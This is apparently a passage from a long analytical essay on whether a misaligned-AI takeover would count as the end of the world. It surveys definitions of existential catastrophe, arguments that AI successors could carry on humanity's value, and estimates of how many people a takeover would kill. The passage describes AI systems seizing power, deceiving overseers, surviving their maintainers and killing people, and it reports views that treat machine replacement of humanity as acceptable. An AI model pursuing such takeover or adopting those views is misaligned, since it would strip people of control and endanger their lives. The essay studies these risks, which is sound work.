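Greenblatt grants that people may disagree about how bad the two peaceful cases are. Those cases may look fine to people already alive, who would live full lives with reasonable resources. He counts them as existential catastrophes because he uses the term to mean the loss of long-run potential. He adds that nobody could be sure beforehand that AI systems that did not represent human interests would behave so mildly.

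Whether prosperous survivors have lost much depends on which kind of power matters. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, for instance to find food and shelter or to form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. *Domination* is being subject to someone else's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit, has power over the players but does not disempower them.

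A peaceful takeover might disenfranchise people without incapacitating them at all. Many would hardly notice, because an ordinary person already has almost no influence over civilisation. Whether they would also be dominated is disputed. On one account that Bales discusses, people are dominated if something can interfere with them illegitimately, even if it never does and they live their whole lives in comfort. Greenblatt suggests a similar practical test of who is in control, based on whether the AI systems could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to.

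Disenfranchisement could also put people's comfort at risk later. Bales points out that many important decisions are currently made by people who care whether humanity survives, and that a takeover by AI systems unconcerned with human welfare would remove this safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that in every decade there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI systems stop providing for people. Most of those alive at the takeover would never see it happen, but over a thousand years the chance would be about 63 per cent. The figure would be much lower if the AI systems had bound themselves to look after people for good. The objection that people might be well off is therefore stronger for the generation that lives through the takeover than for its descendants.

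Bales leaves open whether every kind of disempowerment is bad. He observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is different from the loss of democratic control. If people were already living under a permanent world tyranny, AI rule might be an improvement.

### The comparison with other species

Researchers often compare people under AI rule to other animals under human rule. Ord does so in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his book. He observes that people can choose their future, whereas chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, and attributes this to people's unique mental abilities. If people built something more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the same position as those animals.

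The comparison with chimpanzees illustrates powerlessness well. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. People did not have to hate chimpanzees for this to happen. Whether a patch of forest survives may depend on the price of timber and on laws that chimpanzees had no part in making. Humanity could likewise end up subject to thousands of competing AI systems, even if none of them has any particular plan for people.

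The comparison is weaker evidence that AI systems will gain this power. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. He also suggests that a single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so people may owe much of their power to culture and technology. More importantly, people will control much of the process that produces AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

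The comparison is also a poor guide to how AI systems would treat people, because people treat different species so differently. Blackbirds nest in suburban gardens, and people mostly leave them alone. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one, and most live short lives on farms. People drove the California condor almost to extinction, then captured the last wild birds, bred them and released their descendants. The blackbirds resemble people after a peaceful takeover, the chickens resemble people kept by AI systems for their own purposes, and the condors resemble people AI systems nearly exterminate and then restore. These differences depend largely on which animals people eat, enjoy looking at or feel sorry for, and AI systems may not share those preferences.

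The comparison with chimpanzees may understate what people would lose. Chimpanzees never planned the long-term future of their species, so a group living in a large, safe reserve might have most of what chimpanzees ever had. People in an equally good reserve would have lost the ability to decide what their species does next, which is the loss Ord has in mind. But someone who thinks a good reserve is all people need will not find the comparison persuasive.

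### Potential as a moral judgement

Counting people can show whether humanity has died out, but it can't measure humanity's potential, because that depends on which futures are worth having and how valuable each would be.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists several ways to deny that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, even if the rest of Carlsmith's argument is correct. A critic might expect humanity's descendants to suffer, think that posthuman replacements would be wiser and more numerous than people, or hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Thorstad mentions these arguments only in passing. His own objection is to Carlsmith's earlier claim that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek catastrophic amounts of power. He also has in mind a future without humanity, so the arguments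 need some adjustment for a takeover that leaves survivors.

A critic who gives no weight to people who might never exist would still care about everyone the AI systems killed and how the survivors lived, but not about humanity's failure to settle other galaxies. She would consider the violent seizure far worse than the capture of a state, in which almost nobody would have to die. But if only long-run potential matters, the two are nearly equally bad, because the AI systems end up with almost everything in both.

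People who do care about possible future people can agree on every fact about a takeover and still disagree about how much it destroys. In the violent case, humanity might keep a billionth of the resources within reach, which could still be an entire galaxy. If a future's value is proportional to its resources, people have lost 99.9999999 per cent of the value they could have had. If a flourishing civilisation in one galaxy would already be worth half as much as the best possible future, they have lost about half, leaving aside the people who died.

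The answer also depends on what the AI systems do with their power. Carlsmith accepts that disempowerment would be much less bad if they went on to create a good future, but he doubts that intelligence alone would lead them to do so. If developers program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to conclude that it should win.

The control rule avoids some of these difficulties because it ignores how good or bad the resulting future is. Two forecasters could agree on how to settle a question about AI systems peacefully outcompeting people, even if they disagree about whether that would be a tragedy. But choosing the control rule involves a moral judgement. Someone who would be content with a safe and prosperous life on the AI systems' terms has little reason to say the world ended when those systems took charge.

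## The view that the world would go on

There are two arguments that the world would survive an AI takeover. The first is that, in ordinary speech, the world ends when everyone is dead, so a world with three billion people in it has not ended, whoever rules it. The second, the *successor argument*, is that if the AI systems that took over were intelligent and conscious, they might carry on whatever made humanity valuable, and the world could go on without any humans.

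Someone could use either argument to say that the world survived the takeover of 2045, since three billion people and the AI systems are still there. If the takeover had left nobody alive, it would have been the end of the world in the ordinary sense, and only someone who accepted the successor argument could deny it.

### What people usually mean by the end of the world

In May 2023, many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority. CNN and other outlets reported that experts thought AI could lead to human extinction, but Salon (2023) warned that some notable signatories did not use "extinction" in the sense most people would assume.

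A forecaster and her readers can misunderstand each other in the same way. If she gives the world a 90 per cent chance of surviving to 2050, most readers will probably take her to mean that people will still be alive, not that they will still be in charge. If she means that people will still be in charge, she needs to say so.

People don't always use "the end of the world" to mean the same thing. An Aztec noble who watched Tenochtitlan fall to Cortés in 1521 could have said that the world had ended, and we would understand him, although many of his people were still alive. But he would have meant the world of the Aztecs, and forecasts of survival to 2050 are about everyone's world.

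A test of whether people are alive also has practical advantages. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focused on human extinction rather than global catastrophes more broadly because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They thought computer scientists would have more focused discussions about a fairly concrete outcome whose importance is widely accepted.

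Concreteness matters even more to whoever has to settle a forecast. Under the extinction rule, a judge in 2050 only has to find living people, or more than 5,000 of them if that is the threshold. She doesn't have to establish who controls the power stations or whether humanity could ever regain control of them, so forecasters who disagree about nearly everything else can accept her count.

A head count also keeps moral judgement out of the forecast. The researchers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, without terms such as "value" or "desirable", might have advantages. Scientists who are reluctant to discuss values could use it, and disagreements about values would affect it differently.

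Greaves is not convinced that either point favours a descriptive definition. Under a descriptive definition, people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are. Under an evaluative definition, they agree that every existential catastrophe is terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither is clearly better for discussion. For a forecast, however, the descriptive definition is better, because people need to agree on which events qualify before they can agree on who was right.

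The control rule shares some of this advantage, so the extinction rule's main advantage is that living people are much easier to detect than a permanent loss of control.

### The cost of counting subjection as survival

Under the extinction rule, permanent subjection counts as survival. With a threshold of 5,000 people, the world counts as surviving whether eight billion people are free or AI systems have killed all but 6,000 people and keep those in captivity.

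Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish biological survival from the capacity of civilisation and from people's meaningful agency, and conclude that mortality alone cannot measure how severe a catastrophe is. They give gradual, permanent disempowerment its own branch in their probability model, so that the total includes it even if it involves no disaster.

Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing and that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. She counts this as an existential catastrophe, because such a small chance of escape does little to make up for what people have lost. Under the extinction rule, the world survives the dictatorship, and it would survive even if escape were impossible.

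The extinction rule is an especially poor fit for people who don't think early extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they care far more about preventing suffering than creating happiness. Greaves thinks even these people are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. The rule could therefore lead them to report that the world had survived when the outcome they most wanted to avoid had happened.

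The rule is still a reasonable way to find out whether people are alive, but it misleads readers who assume that survival is good news. A forecaster can reduce that risk by giving a separate probability of takeover.

### Why replacement need not be a catastrophe

The successor argument begins with the question of why human extinction would be worse than the extinction of another species. Greaves gives two answers that do not depend on favouring one's own kind. The first is that humans are unusually *sentient*, by which she means that they have a much greater capacity for well-being than individuals of most other species. The second is that humans are unusually intelligent. Only humans have developed technology that greatly increased their numbers and standard of living, and only humans have a realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe.

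If humans matter so much because they are intelligent and sentient, then being human is not in itself what matters. Greaves considers a future in which *Homo sapiens* evolves until its descendants belong to a different species, and sees no cause for concern in that alone. She applies the same reasoning to a world in which another kind of being, such as genetically enhanced people, artificial intelligences or a mutated competitor species, replaces humans as the dominant species. From an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe either, provided that the replacements are also intelligent and sentient.

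She accordingly revises the extinction-based definition so that an existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. That life includes descendants on other planets, because physical location has no moral importance in itself, but not an unrelated alien civilisation, whose existence would not reduce the loss.

This argument leaves a gap between being able to live well and actually living well. A replacement species could be as sentient as humans and live in misery, or it could number a few thousand and never leave Earth. Greaves deals with this in a footnote. More fundamentally, she wants large numbers of beings to have high welfare throughout the long future. A highly intelligent and sentient species that spread through space in good conditions would achieve this. AI systems with no sentience could also achieve it if they created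 large numbers of other beings who lived well.

So conscious machines are neither enough for a good future nor strictly necessary for one. Greaves concludes that replacement by AI *need not* be an existential catastrophe, a much weaker claim than saying that it would probably be fine.

### Three defences of machine successors

The idea that machines might carry on after humanity also appears outside philosophy. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records three speakers who did not regard a future of people, machines and hybrids as inherently threatening. Two others thought that AI could make extinction less likely by spreading copies of life beyond Earth. One suggestion was to put human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, but this would preserve very little of what Greaves cares about unless somebody opened the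 capsule.

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that human-level AI systems will be "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as whatever parts of that person code for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems tendencies to value love, laughter, law and democracy. Those systems will tend to pass these tendencies on to the better systems they help build, and so, by this definition, they will pass on human genes.

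Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anyone leaving Earth because space is bigger than Earth and its settlers might one day kill everyone who stayed behind. He thinks it is an evolutionary mistake to side against one kind of descendant before any of them exist. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he attributes the hostility partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

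The fear could be justified even if Hanson is right about where it comes from. A father has good reason to fear a son who intends to kill him, even though they share genes. Hanson mostly answers that AI systems will not try to kill everyone any time soon. In 2023 he thought it would be at least decades before they could replace people at most job tasks, and much longer before one could overwhelm all of humanity and every other AI system. If he is right, a takeover is unlikely in the near future, but that has no bearing on whether the world would survive one.

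Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers succession inevitable. He gave four reasons in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that could arrange a different outcome. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

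An inevitable change can still be terrible, and Sutton grants that some outcomes would be bad. He is optimistic because he regards the arrival of designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

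Patel accepted Sutton's four reasons but took little comfort in the idea of kinship with AI. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. A Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting a revolution. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and added that they should want any change to be voluntary rather than imposed.

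That condition rules out a takeover, which by definition happens against the will of the people in power. Sutton defends a succession that people accept, so his view gives little support to the claim that the world would go on after an AI takeover. It is also hard to see how people could choose succession freely if, as he says, nobody can prevent it.

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deals with takeover more directly. In *The standard case for delaying AI* he contrasts it with an asteroid that destroys all complex life. No civilisation would ever come from Earth again after the asteroid, whereas AI systems that took over would continue civilisation even if every human was dead, and they might spread between galaxies and flourish. Someone who wants to maximise well-being, no matter whose it is, cannot simply assume that the two losses are comparable. Barnett suspects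 that people who do assume this are attached to the human species as a category. He thinks a takeover would be more like one generation replacing another.

Barnett explains why the machines might matter morally in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Consciousness has arguably evolved more than once, since many people believe that both octopuses and humans have it, and their last common ancestor was an extremely primitive flatworm. Most theories of consciousness refer to how a mind processes information, and machines could do that too. AI systems would also learn largely from human data, so he expects their preferences to resemble human ones, though not exactly. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that privileging human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary" from an impartial standpoint. He would give AI systems some control of the future, as he would children who did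 not share his exact values.

Barnett is challenging the common assumption that a future under misaligned AI would be worth about as little as an empty one. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future, which is to avoid "roughly zero-value futures" by reducing the risks of human extinction and of misaligned AI takeover. Grouping these two risks together makes sense only under that assumption.

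### What a machine future would be worth

The machines might not be conscious, in which case they could build cities on every planet in the galaxy with no one to enjoy them. A commenter on *The standard case for delaying AI* objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, and that he could not shift the burden of proof by calling his opponents speciesist. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because an AI civilisation might be worth far more or far less than a human one. He thinks people should suspend judgement until they have better evidence.

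This argument can hold even if it is uncertain whether AI systems would be conscious. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and she suggests that "large" could reasonably mean 90 per cent or 50 per cent. In an invented example, AI systems have a 70 per cent chance of being conscious. Their civilisation is worth as much as humanity's would have been if they are conscious, and nothing if they aren't. Replacing humanity would then lose 30 per cent of the expected value, which is below both thresholds. If the chance of consciousness were only 5 per cent, the loss would be 95 per cent, which is above both thresholds, so the replacement would be an existential catastrophe.

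The assumption that conscious machines would produce as much value as people is more open to criticism. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano thinks people trust their AI descendants because they picture children, when corporations would be just as accurate a comparison. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange equivalent of profit. Barnett replies that such an AI could still enjoy its work. He does not think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and satisfying either could make a conscious being happy.

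Greenblatt thinks this misses the key considerations for anyone who wants as much well-being as possible. He expects nearly all the value in either future to come from beings who set out to create it, rather than from the by-products of an economy. For example, an AI civilisation might use a millionth of its energy to run minds that enjoy making paperclips, and the rest to make the paperclips. A civilisation with the same total energy that used a hundredth of it to run equally happy minds would have 10,000 times as many.

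Greenblatt called his comments quick and messy notes and said they were not a positive case for preventing AI control. But if he is right, Barnett has to show that AI systems would be about as likely as humans to spend resources on well-being for its own sake. Barnett answers that humans set a low standard. Few of them are total utilitarians, and when they bring other conscious creatures into existence, they mostly do so to use them, for instance as meat. They also like to preserve wild land that could instead hold data centres full of conscious minds. This is a fair point about people today, but neither Barnett nor his critics have much evidence about what people would do with vastly more power and time to reflect, or about what AI systems would do.

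Some critics reject the impartial standpoint altogether. One commenter said that people care about many things besides pleasant experiences, that AI systems probably wouldn't care about the same things, and that the universe would therefore be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whose lights these were, since his own values differ from those of most humans. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to hear how arbitrary the argument sounds. This comparison works against someone who claims to be impartial, but it has less force against someone who openly prefers a future that people like her would recognise.

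### The people alive at the time

AI systems that killed everyone would have wronged those people, however well the systems lived afterwards. Barnett calls the death of everyone alive a moral disaster, even if the AI systems that replace them are just as valuable. He does not think it would be far worse than billions of people dying of ageing over several decades, which will happen anyway without a cure. But a takeover of this kind would require AI systems to kill people who wanted to live, whereas people can die of old age without anyone doing wrong.

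Barnett uses a trade-off to separate concern for people from concern for the species. Delaying a cure for ageing by a century might reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, but billions would die during the delay. Anyone who accepts the delay must therefore care about something besides the people alive today, such as future generations or the continuation of the species. The successor argument addresses only the loss of these other things, so even if conscious machines made up for it entirely, they would do nothing for the people who had died.

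*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses an extreme case of a future that is good but kills everyone. If pleasure is all that matters, and a superintelligent AI discovers this and acts on it, the AI would turn as much matter as it could into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so everyone would die. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

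Bostrom's compromise makes it much harder to excuse a takeover by the value of the civilisation that follows. If the machines could have had almost all of that civilisation without killing anyone, its value doesn't justify the killing. It doesn't justify ruling the survivors either, since AI systems could flourish across the rest of the universe and leave people to govern themselves on Earth.

### Whether Bostrom's definition is met

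If AI systems kill everyone and carry on, whether that counts as the end of the world under Bostrom's definition depends on how *desirable* the machines' future is. Ord's definition raises much the same question, because he asks readers to include in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people create, in a note that Carlsmith quotes.

| What follows human extinction | Greaves's revised extinction definition | Bostrom's definition |
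|---|---|---|
| Conscious AI systems spread through space and live well | Not an existential catastrophe | Not an existential catastrophe |
| Conscious AI systems live in permanent misery | Not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent, sentient life continues | Existential catastrophe |
| AI systems without consciousness fill space with factories, and nobody else exists | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe, unless the factories are desirable in themselves |
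| AI systems without consciousness create many beings who live well | Depends on whether the new beings are intelligent and count as originating on Earth | Not an existential catastrophe, if their lives make the future desirable enough |

The example of the miserable machines shows why Greaves does not rely on extinction alone, even after widening the term to include successors. Bostrom's definition handles the example better, but only because it includes the word "desirable", and people who disagree about what is desirable will classify the same future differently.

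The same problem arises if people survive. The takeover of 2045 may cost humans most of their potential, but if the AI systems are building a flourishing civilisation elsewhere, intelligent life from Earth may have lost very little of its potential. Someone who read Bostrom's wording literally could then deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, even though the survivors never regained control.

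Under all three counting rules, the world has ended if all humans are dead by 2050, even if conscious machines are thriving. To reflect the successor argument, a forecaster would need another rule, under which the world ends only when no intelligent, conscious beings from Earth are left. That rule would lack the main advantage of the extinction rule, because it is much harder to tell whether a machine is conscious than whether any humans are alive.

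## How many people would die after a takeover, and how soon

Under the extinction and mass-death rules, a takeover counts as the end of the world only if it kills enough people before the deadline. No AI system has taken over the world, so any estimate of how many people a takeover would kill is a judgement, even if it comes from a long calculation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess, and estimates of deaths from a takeover are no more certain.

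### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that about half of the people now living would die if misaligned AI took over, averaged over all the ways a takeover might go. He puts the chance that nobody survives at about 25 per cent.

Both figures use his 300-year window for extinction and his broad definition of death, which includes drastic changes to people's minds without their consent. He also counts anyone AI systems upload without consent as dead, unless that person would be content with it on reflection. An extinction would still count if AI systems later simulated new people. But a judge counting survivors in 2050 would probably count people with drastically changed minds as alive.

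Greenblatt considers three causes of death, the largest of which is industrial expansion that makes Earth unlivable. For this cause, he starts from his 70 per cent chance that a small motive to keep people alive exists and is enough, then makes two small adjustments. First, he gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI systems care a good deal more, giving human survival a weight of over one part in a thousand. Concern that strong would probably overcome the impatience, competition or carelessness that might defeat a weaker motive, so he lowers the chance of such a failure from 20 to 15 per cent. Second, some AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all.

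After these adjustments, he estimates about a 25 per cent chance that expansion would kill a high fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. Averaged over all outcomes, expansion would kill about 30 per cent of people. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points of that average, other cases with very many deaths about 7, and milder cases perhaps another 7.

AI systems might also want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Their training data would contain a lot about humans, so they could end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on such a preference would probably settle on something less specific. He gives this cause an 8 per cent chance of killing many people and a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone.

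The remaining cause is the takeover itself, since AI systems might kill people in order to win, or afterwards to make sure that nobody could challenge them. Weaker systems would be more dangerous here because they would be less confident of winning without killing more people. Failed attempts before a successful takeover could also kill many people, and having more rogue systems makes it more likely that one of them would gain from mass death. But a system that still needed human allies might avoid killing. Greenblatt guesses that, if expansion has not already caused extinction, the takeover kills about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

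| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average |
| AI systems want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. Adding them slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases in which more than one cause would have led to extinction. If the causes were independent, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 77.5 per cent, and the chance of extinction would be 22.5 per cent. The inputs are too rough for this difference to matter.

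Some people survive in the other 75 per cent of takeovers, and he estimates that about 35 per cent die. The overall figure is therefore 25 per cent plus 0.75 × 35 per cent, or about 51 per cent. He doesn't show how he got the 35 per cent, but his other figures give a similar number. For each cause, excluding the cases where it kills everyone, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people, the takeover about 21 per cent, and hostile motives perhaps 3 per cent. If these are independent, together they kill about 36 per cent of people (1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97).

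An average of one half could come from a mixture of takeovers that kill almost nobody and takeovers that kill everyone, which makes it hard to use with the mass-death rule. Suppose the threshold is half of humanity. If exactly 35 per cent of people died in every takeover with survivors, only extinction would reach the threshold, and 25 per cent of takeovers would count as the end of the world. If instead half of humanity died in 70 per cent of the takeovers with survivors and nobody died in the rest, the average would be the same, but about 78 per cent of takeovers would count.

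The estimate also depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance Greenblatt gives that AI systems would have a small motive to keep people alive. One reader who shared many of his intuitions could not put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 12.5 per cent, and a small motive fails 20 per cent of the time, people are safe from expansion in only 10 per cent of takeovers. Expansion would then kill most or all of humanity in up to 90 per cent of takeovers, depending on how many AI systems choose to expand. This change alone brings his estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion.

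Greenblatt doesn't think the disagreement should change what most people do. Whether a takeover kills 25 or 90 per cent of people on average, it would still disempower the survivors and probably make the future much worse. That is a sensible attitude to prevention, but a forecast of survival under the extinction rule depends on both how likely a takeover is and how many people it would kill.

### Whether a takeover would stop halfway

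Another reader of Greenblatt's notes later replied with a higher estimate of deaths. This reader gave a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

Those figures cover every way that superintelligence might turn out, including the good ones. The reader says they imply that, on average, about 89 per cent of people would die in a takeover. The arithmetic works if the first two outcomes always involve a takeover, the last never does, and the middle one kills half of humanity. Takeovers then have a total probability of 37 per cent. The middle outcome accounts for 8 points of that, which are halved to 4, so the average share of people killed is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89 per cent.

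The assumption that a takeover never kills fewer than 1 per cent of people makes a large difference. Greenblatt has described AI systems that gradually come to run a powerful country without needing a massacre. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of that sort, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70 per cent. The 29 per cent also includes the zoo, so it is not quite a probability of extinction.

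The reader expected few takeovers to end with an intermediate death toll, for several reasons. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight desperately, so they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down during a disaster until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. The reply compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around half the passengers. The reader also doubted that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people against the value of distant galaxies. Today's systems are often in a confused or malicious state when they defy people, and a more powerful system in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

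The argument about resistance is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would slowly ruin the planet while billions of people with armies did nothing to stop them. It is less convincing once people can no longer fight, since an AI gains little safety by killing survivors who cannot hurt it. At least one enormous catastrophe in history also stopped short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists arrived. The colonists took over two continents, and many indigenous people lived on under their rule. But the colonists could not have killed everyone, and they often wanted the survivors' labour, which AI systems with enough robots would not need.

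### What past cases suggest

Another way to estimate the risk is to start from a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to a future one that their frequency can serve as a first guess. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of thinking. He used them to estimate the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, and the share of humanity's present resources that it would come to control. His averages were about 0.03 to 4 per cent for extinction and 16 to 26 per cent for control.

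Freitas-Groff gave most weight to one reference class, the arrival of a much more intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, died out after humans reached them. If AGI is to people as people were to these animals, that suggests a 50 per cent chance of human extinction. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape and, as far as he knows, the only one to have caused extinctions. Averaged over all eight, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, and over all 450 or so species of primate, to about 0.1 per cent. We cannot tell from the fossil record which comparison is right.

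He also looked at inventions that people once found threatening. None has caused human extinction, but a short run of survivals doesn't prove that the risk is zero. He used a standard statistical prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), under which the estimated risk starts at 50 per cent and falls with each invention that humanity survives. After *n* survivals and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next threatening invention is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 3.8 per cent after twelve inventions. The estimate therefore depends on how many inventions are counted and, because there are so few, it also depends heavily on the choice of prior.

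Other threats that people have taken seriously, such as asteroids and supernovae, have much lower estimated risks. The highest risk of extinction over fifty years among them was 0.056 per cent. Freitas-Groff notes that AGI could be more dangerous than these threats because it can act deliberately.

The wide range for extinction comes largely from how he combined the classes, because two reasonable ways of averaging the same table gave results that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An ordinary weighted average gave 3.75 per cent over fifty years, while a geometric average, which gives more influence to very low figures, gave 0.03 per cent.

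Freitas-Groff's results suggest that AI systems could gain a great deal of control without killing everyone, as Greenblatt also thinks. His figure for control is an expected share of resources, not a probability of takeover, so dividing the figure for extinction by it does not give the chance that a takeover kills everyone. For example, the expected share would be 20 per cent if AI systems were certain to control exactly a fifth of the world's resources, which would not be a takeover. Freitas-Groff expects the probability of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between his two ranges. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise that depends on subjective choices, and asks people to adjust the results using their own intuition.

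### Whether AI systems could kill everyone

Estimates of this kind assume that extinction is physically possible. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, tested that assumption in a 2025 study, described in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025). Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

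The RAND team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, which would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the population. They could not rule out extinction through a pandemic, but could not determine whether it was likely. They considered deliberate changes to the climate a true extinction threat, but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing them, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

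In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people until it was too late, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer concludes that an AI lacking any of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He adds that people could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

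Most of the difficulty in causing human extinction lies in killing the last survivors. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving fewer than 5,000 would require killing more than 99.9999 per cent of people. Under the mass-death rule, with a threshold of half or even nine-tenths, the world would have ended long before deaths reached that level.

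Other researchers disagree that extinction requires intent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that AI could kill everyone in a way that is "wholly unintentional". Deaths from industrial expansion, which Greenblatt considers the largest cause, would also be unintentional.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether people still run the world. The RAND team imagined that they do, so an AI must hide what it is doing. According to The Sociable, the team thought nobody could change the climate so drastically by accident, partly because the change would have to be concealed from human observers. After a takeover, AI systems would have nobody to hide from, and they could change the climate that much while building things they wanted, without aiming to hurt anyone. The study is therefore better evidence about whether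 AI could exterminate humanity while people still hold power than about what would happen after they lost it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, made a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about 0.01 per cent, and the country surrendered. An AI might likewise gain control with few deaths and cause extinction later, by any means and "over any timespan". A commenter replied that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone.

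The commenter is right about what RAND studied, but the objection still matters for predicting what follows a takeover, because rulers can do many things to a population that outsiders cannot. In the Rotterdam example, the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of their people to live, and most did. This shows that control can change hands with few deaths, which is a reason to expect survivors at first, but it isn't evidence of how an AI would use its control afterwards.

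### Extinction as a high bar

ÓhÉigeartaigh reached a conclusion closer to RAND's in his review for Cambridge University Press. He surveyed research on possible causes of human extinction, from supervolcanoes to physics experiments, and judged that extinction "remains a very high bar", even for several of these threats together. He cites a study that used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the risk from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. He thinks it is unclear how plausible extinction is from many human-made threats.

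The gap between mass death and extinction is especially wide for nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, over half of humanity, mostly through famine, though another team predicts much less severe effects. He thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

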